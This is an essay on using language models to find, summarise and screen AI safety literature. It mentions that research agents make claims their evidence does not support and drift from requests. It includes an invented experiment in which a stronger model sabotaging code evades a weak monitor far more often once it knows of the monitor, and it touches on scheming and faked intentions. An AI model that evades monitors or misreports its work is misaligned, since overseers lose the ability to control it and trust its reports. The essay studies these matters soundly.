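# Using AI to Search, Summarise, Map and Prioritise AI Safety Research

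## Where AI safety research is published and what language models can do with it

AI safety research is the study of how to build, test and govern AI systems so that they do what people intend and cause no serious harm. A large part of it is called alignment research, which *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes as the field that tries to ensure AI benefits humans. Alignment topics range from learning what people value to designing institutions that could coordinate on AI. Researchers now use language models, AI systems such as Claude or GPT that read and write text, to search, summarise and sort this literature. How well that works depends first on where the literature is published.

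### The publication channels

Most of the field's output sits outside journals. When Kirchner and colleagues collected it in 2022, they drew on eight kinds of source.

| Channel | What it is | Items in the 2022 collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Forum | Curated web forum for technical alignment research | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal sites | Pages of research groups, laboratory teams and individuals | 1,326 |
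| arXiv | Free server where researchers post papers before peer review, or without it | 707 |
| Wikis | Reference entries that the community writes | 582 |
| Transcripts | Lectures and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter | Summaries from the Alignment Newsletter | 420 |
| Other reports | Full-length manuscripts outside arXiv | 372 |
| Books | Full-length books | 23 |

LessWrong, the larger forum linked to the Alignment Forum, supplied about 28,000 more posts, but these covered all sorts of subjects, so Kirchner and colleagues used them only for comparison. The table probably undercounts arXiv papers. The number collected fell suspiciously after 2019, and the team trained a classifier to look for the ones they had missed. The split between the two main channels matters more than the totals, because theoretical work tended to go to the Alignment Forum and applied work to arXiv, so a reader who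 follows only one gets a lopsided view of the field.

Some work never reaches a public page. Kirchner and colleagues mention half-public manuscripts and instant messages. The LessWrong thread *What are the best non-LW places to read on alignment progress?* lists a couple of Discord servers, as well as the blogs of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The person who started the thread thought keeping up would take more than one full-time job.

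Peer-reviewed conferences also publish AI safety research, but they cover some topics much less than others. For the 2026 LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a language model classified the 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019, and labelled 2,328 of them as safety papers. Nine of these concerned control, which means keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. Five concerned model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. The model was given only titles and abstracts, so the counts are approximate, but misclassification is unlikely to explain such low numbers. Someone who searched only the proceedings would underestimate how much research on control exists.

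A journal dedicated to AI alignment began inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open to everyone in October. Its founders complain, in *An alignment journal features and policies*, that traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature, that machine learning conferences overrate short-term capabilities, and that forums are fast but give most posts no deep expert review. The new journal will not cover the whole field either. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, its editors will reject benchmark papers, as well as evaluations that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance. arXiv now requires computer science review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before it will consider them, according to a notice on its blog, *Attention Authors* (2025). Newcomers look for overviews and arguments about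 priorities, and the rule gives the people who write them another reason to post them elsewhere.

### Why academic search covers it poorly

Academic search engines rely on bibliographic data, and forum posts contain little of it. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* require a site to consist primarily of scholarly articles and to show each article's full text or complete abstract. They list book reviews and editorials as unsuitable, and LessWrong has many of both. Google Scholar's software also looks for a marked reference section in which every entry is a formal citation. Forum authors usually credit earlier work through links within sentences, which create no citation record. According to the guidelines, works whose references the software cannot match may rank low or be left out.

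Google Scholar still lists some forum posts. In *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, a thread about a neighbouring forum for people interested in effective altruism, a commenter could not explain why the listings had the wrong titles or which posts qualified. Partial coverage is arguably worse for a searcher than none, because a few results give the impression that the forum is covered.

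Following citations from paper to paper can also miss research published outside arXiv. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers, collected everything that cited at least three of them, and acknowledged that this would underrepresent blog posts and anything without an arXiv version. Commenters noticed that it lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits, a website for research on the inner workings of language models, and everything from Distill, an online machine learning journal. The commenter who suggested Transformer Circuits had overlooked the arXiv copies of its papers, and attributed this to the copies having almost no citations.

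The field's vocabulary also changes. Much of what writers around 2019 called "deceptive alignment" is now called "scheming", so someone who searches only for the newer term will miss the older discussion. Whole topics, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, went from almost no conference papers to dozens within a few years. Academic databases also label rather different work as "safety". *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, estimates that about 30,000 safety-related articles came out between 2017 and 2022, and the themes it highlights include data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. It highlights nothing like alignment foundations, the attempt to formalise the field's basic concepts, which was the largest of five clusters in Kirchner and colleagues' collection.

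### Five jobs

Language models can do five jobs with this literature: find relevant documents, summarise them, map the field they belong to, recommend them to particular readers, and judge which of them matter. Products tend to combine several of these jobs. A London School of Economics guide, with product details from 2024, describes Elicit as a tool that searches for papers and tabulates their findings and limitations, and Connected Papers as one that mainly maps related literature. This makes it tempting to trust a tool at one job because it did well at another.

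An invented example shows why that is a mistake. Suppose a short experiment on the Alignment Forum, titled "Does It Help to Know the Monitor Is There?", uses a small language model to monitor a stronger one for sabotage as it writes code. The small model catches 54 of 60 attempts when the stronger model has no information about the monitor, and 24 of 60 when it has that information.

A search tool may easily find this post because its title matches the question. The summary could then read "a small monitor catches 90% of sabotage", which is the correct number but omits the condition the experiment was designed to test. Even with an accurate summary, a mapping tool might file the post under software security because most of its words are about code, and readers browsing the control category would not find it. A recommender could show it to people who have clicked on ten posts about monitoring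 and already suspect the result, but not to an engineer who is about to tell a model about the monitor watching it. A tool that scores importance may also rank the post low for its small sample and missing citations, even when that engineer needs it.

Each task requires different information. A tool can find a post by matching its subject, but needs the full text to summarise it. Mapping a post requires information about the rest of the field, and recommending one requires information about the reader. Judging a post's importance requires knowledge of what people would do differently if the result held up, which is mostly not written in the post.

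### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the engineer does ask, "Do monitors still catch sabotage when the AI knows about them?" The answer depends largely on the index that the tool's makers built earlier. They gathered documents, usually cut the long ones into passages, and computed an embedding for each piece, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts on similar subjects have embeddings that are close together. Kirchner and colleagues, for instance, used SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, to embed each article's title and abstract together. The first errors arise while the index is being built. If the makers never collected the Alignment Forum, no later step can retrieve the invented post. If they cut a document in the wrong place, "54 of 60" ends up in one passage and the condition in the next.

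The tool then computes an embedding for the question and compares it with the stored ones, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's embedding and d the document's. The value is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The tool keeps the top-scoring passages, perhaps a hundred. Two measures describe how good that selection is:

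recall = relevant documents kept / all relevant documents that exist

precision = relevant documents kept / all documents kept

If the literature contains 40 relevant documents and the tool keeps 50, of which 30 are relevant, recall is 30/40 = 75% and precision is 30/50 = 60%. Keeping more documents can raise recall and never lowers it, but it usually lowers precision. A user can estimate precision by reading the results. Recall is harder to estimate because the results don't include the relevant documents that the tool missed.

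Embeddings have a mathematical limit, which Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n there should be some query that ranks exactly those k on top, with a gap in score of at least 2γ above the rest. Then the number of dimensions, that is, the length D of each list of numbers, must satisfy

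D ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) counts the possible sets. The proof is a packing argument: every set needs its own query point, the points must keep a minimum distance from one another, and a sphere in few dimensions has room for only so many. With γ = 0.1, a million passages and sets of a hundred, the bound is 425 dimensions. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096, so for a literature the size of AI safety this particular limit does not bite.

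Embedding models can do badly even on simple searches. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what imaginary people like and asked 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two right answers. The embedding models of 2025 struggled to reach 20% recall in their first hundred results, while plain keyword search came close to a perfect score. The team then replaced words in the documents with synonyms on a smaller version of the test. Keyword search lost more than 89% of its score, and one of the better embedding models lost 38.9%. The synonym result is more worrying for AI safety, which renames its concepts every few years, and is a good reason to run both kinds of search and pool the results. A language model can then read and reorder those results, but it can't add papers that the searches missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given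 all 46 documents of the smaller test at once.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the tool then gives the language model the question and the selected passages, and the model writes an answer that cites them. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to scientific literature. A good answer for the engineer would report that the catch rate fell from 54 in 60 to 24 in 60 in one experiment, and would cite the post. The model can make mistakes even when it has the right passage. It may present the result of one experiment as a general law, attribute the claim to a neighbouring source, fill a gap from memory of its training text, or cite a work that does not exist.

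When each stage runs only once, later stages don't correct early mistakes. *SurveyWeave* (2026) criticises older systems for writing literature surveys on these grounds, because errors in retrieval or organisation carry through to the final text. Losses also compound across stages. If each of five stages independently kept a needed finding intact 95% of the time, the finding would survive all five only about 77% of the time.

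Research agents, which companies also sell as "deep research", can use what they read to search again. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes them as a loop: plan searches, retrieve and read the sources, update, and repeat until there is enough for a report. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) formalises this by giving the agent a state, made up of its current plan, the evidence so far and its working notes, that changes with every action. Given the engineer's question, an agent might search for "monitor awareness", find little, read a post that uses the phrase "untrusted monitoring", and search again with that phrase.

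In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the step-by-step records of agents that could search, open a page or stop, and found several ways this loop can fail. Some agents kept sending vague queries, some relied on search-result snippets without opening the page, and some stopped too early. In the engineer's case, relying on snippets could mean reading "54 of 60" and moving on. When writing, agents overlooked contradictions between sources, made claims that their evidence did not support, or drifted away from the request.

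Agents differ in whether they more often drift from the request or make unsupported claims. On 100 report-writing tasks, an agent running on GPT-5 drifted from the request in 51 and made unsupported claims in 25. A second agent, with a different design and the Step-3.5-Flash model, drifted in 7 and made unsupported claims in 80. Yu and colleagues changed the design and the model together, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference. GPT-5 also marked the reports. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so the rates are of little use now. The difference still matters when deciding how to check a report. Opening every citation would expose many of the second agent's errors but miss most of the first's, because a report can cite its sources correctly and still not answer the question.

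## The case for AI research tools made for AI safety

General tools already search and summarise scientific papers, so anyone who wants to build special ones for AI safety needs a reason. The people who started such projects around 2022 gave one that comes down to four premises:

1. Reading, and working out who has done what, hold safety research back.
2. Language models can do much of that work or make it faster.
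3. The gain goes to safety research more than to research that makes AI more capable.
4. Building tools early pays off when better models arrive.

Because reading is slow and models are capable, research tools would be worth building in any field. The claim about who gains makes this an argument about safety, and the claim about timing is the reason to start now instead of waiting for a company to build the tools.

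### Reading as a bottleneck

The most direct evidence is a small survey. In March 2022, the team that compiled that year's collection of alignment texts asked alignment researchers how they worked and which tools would help them. Twenty-two people responded, though some skipped questions. About half of them published mainly on the Alignment Forum.

Respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming, but the balance depended on the kind of work. Conceptual researchers mentioned reading posts and papers most often. Coding and debugging took by far the most time for those who programmed or worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and one respondent put it at 70–75% of their interpretability hours. Two respondents put reading at about 10% and 20% of their time.

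Those shares limit what faster reading can save. If reading takes a fraction r of someone's time and a tool makes it k times faster, their work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − r + r/k)

With r = 0.2 and k = 2, the formula gives 1/0.9, a gain of about 11%. Not repeating work that somebody has already done may be a larger benefit, but the formula leaves it out. One respondent wanted to find out whether others had thought about the same thing under different names, and expected this to save a lot of time. The formula also leaves out the insights researchers could lose if a tool reads for them. Respondents named reading as their second most common source of insight, after talking to people.

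When asked about their frustrations in the survey, some people said that there was too much to read, that the right papers were hard to find and that reading was slow. Reading was one of several bottlenecks, as people also complained about slow writing, slow coding, difficult mathematics, a shortage of good ideas and a lack of feedback.

The team also described some possible tools and asked respondents to assume the tools worked, even if that seemed unrealistic with GPT-3, the language model many of them knew. Many strongly agreed that getting feedback on drafts from an AI version of their favourite alignment researchers would make them more productive. They were less interested in a mirror of the Alignment Forum where GPT would write the posts and comments. Respondents themselves suggested summaries, better search, a recommender system, a chatbot to answer questions about a post, and a way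 to see who was working on what.

One respondent wrote that tools for understanding large bodies of literature would not accelerate alignment as much, and might accelerate neutral or harmful research. The same closing comments include a suspicion that alignment depends more on understanding the strange, half-formed ideas of a few people who know what they are doing. This is a good objection for conceptual work, where the important texts may be a dozen posts that need slow reading and a conversation with their author. It is weaker for experimental work, where people often just need to know whether anyone has already run the experiment.

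Twenty-two answers can show that a need exists, but they give little evidence of how common it is. If 11 of 22 randomly chosen researchers wanted a tool, the 95% confidence interval for the whole field would run from roughly 30% to 70%. A need shared by one researcher in ten would be missing from about one such sample in ten, since 0.9²² ≈ 0.10. These respondents chose to answer a survey about tools run by people who wanted to build them, so they were not a random sample. The team also used GPT-3 to extract the key points from the free-text answers, so the model may have influenced some of the reported themes.

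Later surveys don't fill the gap. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* is mostly about the psychological and intellectual make-up of the research community. Another survey, due to close in September 2026, asked safety researchers which open-source tools they wished for, but its organiser was mainly looking for software for running experiments. Based on its own survey of AI use, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommends defining the quantity of interest carefully, and asking managers or people who study productivity before individual contributors. Following this advice would improve a repeat of the 2022 survey, which asked individual researchers whether a tool would make them "more productive" and left them to decide what that meant.

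### What language models can take over

In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Abram Demski, who wanted models to work as research assistants, compared using them for programming with using them for mathematical and philosophical work on technical safety. Even when the code was bad at first, he could keep pointing out problems until it ran. For the safety work, he wrote, "I just get garbage". The models agreed with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him, and when they did try structured reasoning, it was usually wrong. He found this puzzling because both tasks turn an informal description into a formal one, a program in one case and a set of axioms in the other.

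Demski thought that a shortage of training text might be part of the explanation, and that mathematical philosophy might also be harder. A commenter on another forum post had estimated that all alignment research came to about 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and that only a small part of it was clear and correct solutions to problems.

One person who replied to Demski thought that retrieval could partly make up for the missing training data, and pointed to a chatbot that answers from a database of AI safety articles. Another noted that many safety researchers spend much of their time on fairly ordinary machine learning and mathematics, where the complaint applies less. A third suspected that the problem was Demski's prompts. Demski said he typed pages of thoughts and occasionally pressed enter. This commenter had no success with long conversations and preferred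 to ask one question, rephrase it and try again.

Demski reported no systematic experiments, and most of his experience was with versions of Claude older than Claude 3. He also wondered whether models help beginners more than experts, in which case they might have helped him more with programming than with safety research only because he was worse at programming. His complaint is stronger evidence about models as collaborators than as search tools, because a model that adds nothing to an expert's argument may still find old posts that make the same argument.

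He proposed that AI companies make it a safety priority for their models, including public ones, to be more useful for safety research than for capabilities research. He wanted engineers to build tools with safety researchers, who would test them and give feedback. He argued that these researchers should have their own approach to safety, because if their main approach is to use AI to accelerate safety research, the project is circular and easily loses its grounding.

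He also thought a thumbs-up button was much too crude for expert feedback. In the interface he sketched, a researcher highlights a bad passage and selects or writes a correction. The system then suggests changes to the model's constitution (its written principles) that would prevent the mistake in future. The researcher sees examples of what a change would do, including side effects, and revises it before accepting.

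Models have improved a great deal since then, though unevenly. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* reports that on tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, AI systems can often do work that would take the best human experts many months, and in some cases years. They make big errors along the way but recover by noticing what isn't working. When they fail, it is often because the task needs new ideas. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?*, an excerpt from an April 2026 investor update, describes a similar pattern. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos hallucinates far less than earlier models, but is weak at calibration and at working out which strategies would succeed when it cannot easily check. Elicit expected the next generation to be somewhat, but not radically, better at such tasks.

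Part of Demski's work has therefore moved to tasks that models do well. Once he has stated a conjecture precisely, software can check a proof of it, but it is still hard to check whether he chose the right axioms. Literature work is similar. A reader can quickly confirm that a quotation appears in a paper, but checking a search's recall takes much longer, and finding out whether the paper was worth reading takes longer still.

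### Who gains from faster research

A tool that finds papers on monitoring AI systems can usually find papers on training more powerful ones too. People building such tools in 2022 took this dual-use problem seriously. One of them conceded that developing the tools would do net harm, especially if they were available to everybody or built by a company with a profit motive, but thought that giving them only to alignment researchers would be good. That builder's team planned to tailor its tools to the safety community and keep its methods private, though it released its text dataset. Even announcing a feature can help others copy it. OpenAI had released a feature for inserting text without explaining how it worked, and people this builder knew figured out a way to do it.

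How much harm an open tool does depends on how one measures it. A commenter told Demski that a tool that multiplies everyone's efforts equally is still a net loss, because people put more effort into capabilities than into safety. Demski shared the worry, which is justified in absolute terms. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 capabilities researchers and 50 safety researchers, making everyone 10% more productive adds the equivalent of 100 capabilities researchers and 5 safety researchers.

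But suppose that what matters is how much safety research people complete before AI reaches some level of capability. If a tool speeds up safety research by a fraction a and capabilities research by a fraction b, that amount changes by a factor of

(1 + a) / (1 + b)

If a tool speeds up safety research and capabilities research equally, the amount of safety research done in time stays the same. The tool still does harm, because work it doesn't speed up, such as legislation, has fewer years in which to catch up. The tool increases the amount of safety research done in time only if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities research.

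Ought, the nonprofit that created Elicit, answered a version of this objection in 2022. It reasoned that if Elicit had a large effect on capabilities, that would be because it was very useful, so it should be very useful for safety too. This is a reason to expect a and b to rise together, but it doesn't show that a is larger. Ought also said that it would shift the balance towards safety by concentrating on safety researchers, especially conceptual ones, and admitted that it was "not doing this very well today".

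Keeping safety research tools private made more sense when there were few good tools. By late 2026, it achieves little for ordinary literature search, because a capabilities researcher who is shut out of a private tool can use something like Elicit instead. Elicit offers search over more than 138 million papers through an API, and since July 2026 it has provided a server that connects its functions to users' own AI agents. Safety researchers can use it too, so a private tool should get credit only for what it adds beyond tools like Elicit.

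A tool made for AI safety can mostly add the forum material that general tools miss. Better access to a 2019 argument about scheming probably does little for someone trying to train a more capable model. The gain would therefore go mainly to safety even if the tool were public, and keeping it private would shut out newcomers, who need orientation most. There can also be practical reasons to limit access. In the replies to Demski, a developer of the safety chatbot offered researchers a version with a choice of models but did not post it publicly, because strangers could have used up its credits.

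The dual-use objection is stronger against tools that do more than help people read. Demski suggested training models to work with proof assistants (programs that check mathematical proofs) and acknowledged that this was more worrying because it would improve the models' general abilities.

### From Ought to Elicit

Elicit shows what can happen to a safety project once its tool finds a wider market. It began at Ought, which had received about $9 million from philanthropic funders by July 2022. Ought's aim was broader than AI safety literature. It wanted to "automate and scale open-ended reasoning" by supervising the steps of the reasoning instead of training a system on whether its final answers looked good.

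James Brady, Elicit's head of engineering, gave the example question "Was this a double-blind study?" The system would split it into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. The question about participants leads to asking whether there was a placebo, and eventually whether a particular paragraph mentions one. A model can answer that last question with a confidence level and point to the relevant phrases.

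Ought gave two reasons why this should help with safety. First, training on outcomes works poorly for questions whose outcomes are hard to measure, such as whether a plan has bad long-term consequences, so AI might otherwise become much better at persuading people than at helping them plan. Second, Ought explained in a public question session in August 2022 that a system trained as a whole on a feedback signal may learn to fake good intentions during training. Ought hoped that smaller models with well-specified tasks would leave less room for unnoticed scheming.

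Literature review was a place to demonstrate this method, and Brady hoped that others would copy it "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe". That plan conflicts with keeping tools private, because Elicit needs many users and public success to serve as an example to other companies.

Elicit had about 1,500 users a month at the time. In the question session, a team member said Ought had to actively manage a tension between product and research, and imagined that a for-profit company would find it harder to make good choices. In September 2023 Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits but also commits to a public purpose. Ought sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff (Ought, 2023). An independent board made the decision with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an outside valuation. The board argued that Elicit could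 now raise money and grow. Ought kept an equity stake and expected to do very little for the next few years.

Elicit did grow. It announced $9 million in funding and said more than 200,000 researchers used it each month, including some at OpenAI. One of its investors was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. By February 2025 Elicit reported over 400,000 researchers a month, had raised another $22 million, and said it would expand beyond academic research. Its website now has a page headed *AI for pharmaceutical research*.

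Elicit remained concerned about AI risk. In October 2023 it still described two contributions to safety: better reasoning about important decisions and a working example of process supervision. It counted support for technical alignment research as a narrow part of the first. Its April 2026 update discusses AI risk at length before turning to business. But Elicit writes that it can't start with problems that lack good revenue potential, and that organisations like to buy things with clean, measurable payoffs. The best fit it had found was health economics, where drug companies estimate how cost-effective their products are. It had agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest drug companies. Elicit acknowledged that this was not the most central field for managing the arrival of advanced AI, but hoped to reach policy and government from there.

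A company set up to serve safety researchers would probably face the same pressure, since they are few and the drug industry has far more money. Grants can relieve some of this pressure, but Ought had grants and still concluded that Elicit needed investors. Elicit is at best weak support for the claim that safety gains most, because its direct benefits now go largely to other fields and its indirect benefits depend on whether other developers adopt its methods.

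### Building before better models arrive

The 2022 team wanted alignment researchers to get a disproportionate share of the benefit in the first six months after the release of a very capable future model. To achieve this, it needed interfaces, a supply of data and experienced engineers in place beforehand. The team would also learn from early prototypes what researchers found useful. One survey respondent was sceptical, because the most valuable tools on the list required AI so capable that they might arrive too late to help.

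General progress in AI could also make the early work worthless. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* offers guidelines for avoiding projects that get swamped by commercial interests or by the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised, hand-built ones. This is a serious problem for tools that mainly compensate for a model's current weaknesses. For example, a method for fitting a long paper into a small model loses its value when the next model can read the whole paper.

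Other parts last longer. In December 2025 Elicit compared Claude Opus 4.5 with an older Claude and models from Google and OpenAI on extracting data and writing reports, and found that Opus 4.5 did best. A team with its own tests and a working product can run such a comparison whenever a new model appears and switch to the best one. A well-kept collection of forum posts would still be useful after the switch, as would knowledge of what researchers ask for.

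Relationships with users may be the hardest part to put off. In its April update, Elicit says it expects to automate much of the company but finds human relationships hard to speed up with AI, so it should start building them "earlier than feels right". For a safety tool, that would mean getting to know its intended users, including researchers who, like the sceptical respondent of 2022, think they need something else.

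## Finding the relevant papers and posts

"Search" covers three tasks. The easiest is looking up a known work, such as a post a researcher read two years ago and half remembers. Another is finding some good works on a question, which may be all an engineer wondering about monitors needs. The hardest is finding every work on a question. A researcher about to spend four months on an experiment wants to know whether anyone has already run it, and missing one post can waste that time.

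A failed search is easy to notice in the first two tasks, because people recognise the post they were looking for and can judge a few papers by reading them. But someone who needs every relevant paper can't tell from a list of nine good ones whether the literature contains nine or forty.

A tool can be good at finding some relevant works and poor at finding all of them. Suppose 40 relevant works exist and a tool returns ten works, nine of them relevant. Its precision is 90%, and a newcomer would be happy with the list. But it found only nine of the 40, so its recall is 22.5%. The 31 it missed are probably not a random sample, because a tool that ranks by similarity to the question tends to put conventionally worded works on top and miss those with odd titles or older vocabulary. The researcher is also less likely to know about those works.

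### Benchmarks of literature search

For *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) tested 57 research agents, including the Asta tools built by their own employer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). One of their tests, PaperFindingBench, has 48 queries for a known paper ("the alpha-geometry paper"), 43 for papers that match details such as venue or citations, and 242 for papers about a subject. Asta Paper Finder scored highest, with 39.7 out of 100, and a general agent running on GPT-5 scored 26.4. In another test, where agents only had to get one target paper into their first 30 results, the same two systems scored 90.7 and 82.7.

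Only part of the gap comes from the difference between finding one paper and finding all of them, because the tests also use different kinds of queries. Bragg and colleagues chose many of the PaperFindingBench queries because Paper Finder had struggled with them. The one-paper test uses biology questions from LitQA2, a set by the developers of PaperQA, another literature agent.

Nobody has a complete list of the relevant papers for the subject queries, so Bragg and colleagues estimated how many there were. They ran several lenient versions of Paper Finder, pooled the results and multiplied the total by a factor between 2 and 10 to allow for papers that every version had missed. They then calculated recall against that estimate, though the wide range of the factor shows how uncertain the true total is.

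Tools look much better when they write answers than when they list papers. On 100 computer science questions in the same suite, Elicit scored 85.5 and the best version of Asta Scholar QA scored 87.9. But Bragg and colleagues drew the points a complete answer should cover from the answers of the systems being tested and of two language models without search, so no system lost marks for a paper they all overlooked. Nature Asia (2026) reports that answers from OpenScholar, which Ai2 helped to develop, were more helpful than those of expert annotators around 50% to 70% of the time, but an answer can be helpful, and even faithful to its sources, while omitting half the literature.

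Two newer benchmarks measure coverage more directly. *INSPIRE* (2026) gave agents the problem that each of 476 computer science papers had solved, but not the solution, and asked them to find the earlier work the paper built on. Agents could only use literature from at least three months before the paper. The best agent scored 0.284, where 1 means that the top ten results are the best possible ten in the best order. Agents found a single useful predecessor more easily than a broad set.

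*TaxoBench* (2026) gave seven research agents the topics of expert-written surveys and measured what share of the papers cited in those surveys each agent found. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 20.92%. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found 25.14%. The newer agents found more mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. *WisPaper* (2025), a specialised system that searches a scholarly index, found 22.26% on the same surveys.

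These numbers probably understate the agents' performance. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues against treating human citation lists as the correct answer, because authors also cite software and foundational papers that have little to do with the topic. Still, even if half the papers in the surveys were off-topic and o3 had found only papers from the other half, its recall would rise to just 42%. Stronger models released since then may well do better, but a researcher who needs all the relevant work shouldn't assume that a single agent's report contains it.

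### A screening pipeline, step by step

People who need to find everything relevant usually gather far too many candidates and then discard most of them. Systematic reviews use this method. They are literature reviews in which the reviewers fix the question and the inclusion rules in advance, then try to find every study that meets them. The process is slow. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites an average of 67 weeks per review, and an earlier finding that people take about 89 seconds to screen one paper.

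The pipeline starts with gathering candidates, which works better when searches are combined with following citations. In one example from *ScholarQuest* (2026), an agent had to find 11 papers on video summarisation with deep reinforcement learning. Its first four searches found nine, and it found the other two later by following citations from papers it already had, taking 20 steps in total. Two rival agents stopped at eight and seven. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* reports that a system that read a whole paper and then followed its bibliography, and the bibliographies of the works it found, had about ten times the recall of keyword search. Someone who starts with only a question has no bibliography to follow and should expect a smaller gain. For forum posts, the equivalent is to collect the links in the text and the later posts that link back.

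The next step is to group duplicates and screen each group as one item. The same experiment can appear as a forum post, an arXiv paper, a company blog entry and a newsletter summary, often with different titles. If all four are listed separately, a reader may count one result as four. Grouping them is safer than deleting three, because the forum version may have a comment that points out a mistake.

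A language model then decides whether each candidate is relevant. It usually gets a title, an abstract and a list of criteria, which may combine in a rule such as "meets criteria 1 and 2, and not exclusion 1". The model can give an overall verdict, or it can judge each criterion and leave software to apply the rule. Applying the rule in software is easier to audit, but one wrong judgement can exclude a good paper. When Huotala and colleagues tried this with eight recent models, the models missed an average of about ten more relevant papers each, out of roughly 360 in the sample. They also recommend spelling out abbreviations, because a model may read "CI" as "confidence interval" when the criterion means "continuous integration", and removing criteria that nobody could check from an abstract.

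People then read the papers the model kept. Noticing and discarding an irrelevant one takes them a minute or two, but they never see a relevant one that the model dropped. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* draws the usual conclusion that screening should put recall first and tolerate imprecision. One way to do this is to let the model answer "maybe" and keep all of those papers.

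The last step is to read a random sample of what the model dropped. Reviewers need this sample to estimate the filter's recall on their own question, even though nearly everything in it will be irrelevant.

### How many discards to check

Suppose the search gathers 3,000 items, of which 800 are relevant, and the filter has 90% recall and 60% precision. The filter keeps 0.9 × 800 = 720 relevant items. These make up 60% of what it keeps, so it keeps 720/0.6 = 1,200 items.

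| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter keeps | 720 | 480 | 1,200 |
| Filter drops | 80 | 1,720 | 1,800 |
| Total | 800 | 2,200 | 3,000 |

At 89 seconds each, screening all 3,000 items by hand would take 74 hours, and screening the 1,200 takes about 30. This saves 44 hours, but the reviewers miss 80 relevant items and have no way of noticing from the results.

If they read n of the 1,800 discards at random, the probability that none of the 80 turns up is

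C(1720, n) / C(1800, n)

where C(a, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from a. This is close to (1 − 80/1800)ⁿ, and it falls below 5% at n = 65. So 65 discards, or just over an hour and a half of reading, give a 95% chance of noticing that the filter loses relevant work. The number rises quickly when fewer relevant items are missing.

| Relevant items among the 1,800 discards | Discards to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
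| --- | --- |
| 80 | 65 |
| 20 | 250 |
| 5 | 811 |
| 1 | 1,710 |

Estimating how many relevant items the filter missed takes a much larger sample than noticing that it missed some. In a sample of 65, the reviewers would find about three relevant items, which is consistent with roughly 20 to 230 missing overall, so the filter's recall could be anywhere from 76% to 97%. In a sample of 300, they would typically find 13 and could estimate that 40 to 120 are missing, which puts recall between about 86% and 95%.

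The bottom row of the table matters most to a researcher asking whether an experiment has already been done. There may be only one post about it, and sampling is very unlikely to find that post. That researcher would do better to loosen the filter, or to test beforehand whether it keeps a dozen relevant posts they already know.

Sampling the discards also can't detect relevant works that never made it into the 3,000. Running two different searches and comparing their results gives a rough estimate of how many works are missing. If one search finds 500 relevant works, another finds 400, and 250 appear in both, then the first search caught 250 of the second search's 400. If it caught the same share of the whole literature, about 800 relevant works exist. This calculation assumes that the searches miss works independently. Two searches that use the same vocabulary will miss the same posts, which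 makes the estimate too low.

### Trials of model screening

The filter in the example is better than many that researchers have tested. Huotala and colleagues ran the largest recent test outside medicine, using 15 models and 34,528 papers from 24 published software engineering reviews. On a sample of 1,726 papers, seven older models missed 49% of the relevant ones on average, and eight newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 59%. A filter that missed 59% would have dropped 472 of the 800 relevant items in the example.

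The newer models seem to be stricter, and are probably not worse at understanding abstracts. Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 75% and a recall of 38%, while the much older GPT-4o had 51% and 64%. The two scored nearly the same on a measure that accounts for both kinds of error. Most of the newer models ran at a low reasoning setting, and for this comparison all of them used the prompt that Huotala and colleagues had written for the older models. Prompting them to keep doubtful papers might recover much of the recall, though clarifying the criteria in seven of the reviews helped only slightly.

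The choice of review mattered more than the choice of model. The nine models that screened all 34,528 papers missed, on average, from 18% of the relevant papers in one review to 85% in another. So a good result on someone else's question is weak evidence that a model will work on yours. Adding a second model may not help much, because the models mostly agreed with one another and may be making the same mistakes. In an earlier trial that Huotala and colleagues describe, two models together found 99% of the relevant papers, while the best single model found 98%.

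Results from medicine often look better. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, GPT-4o kept all 13 studies that the human reviewers finally selected, along with 96 others. This is encouraging, but a filter with a true recall of 80% would keep all 13 about one time in twenty.

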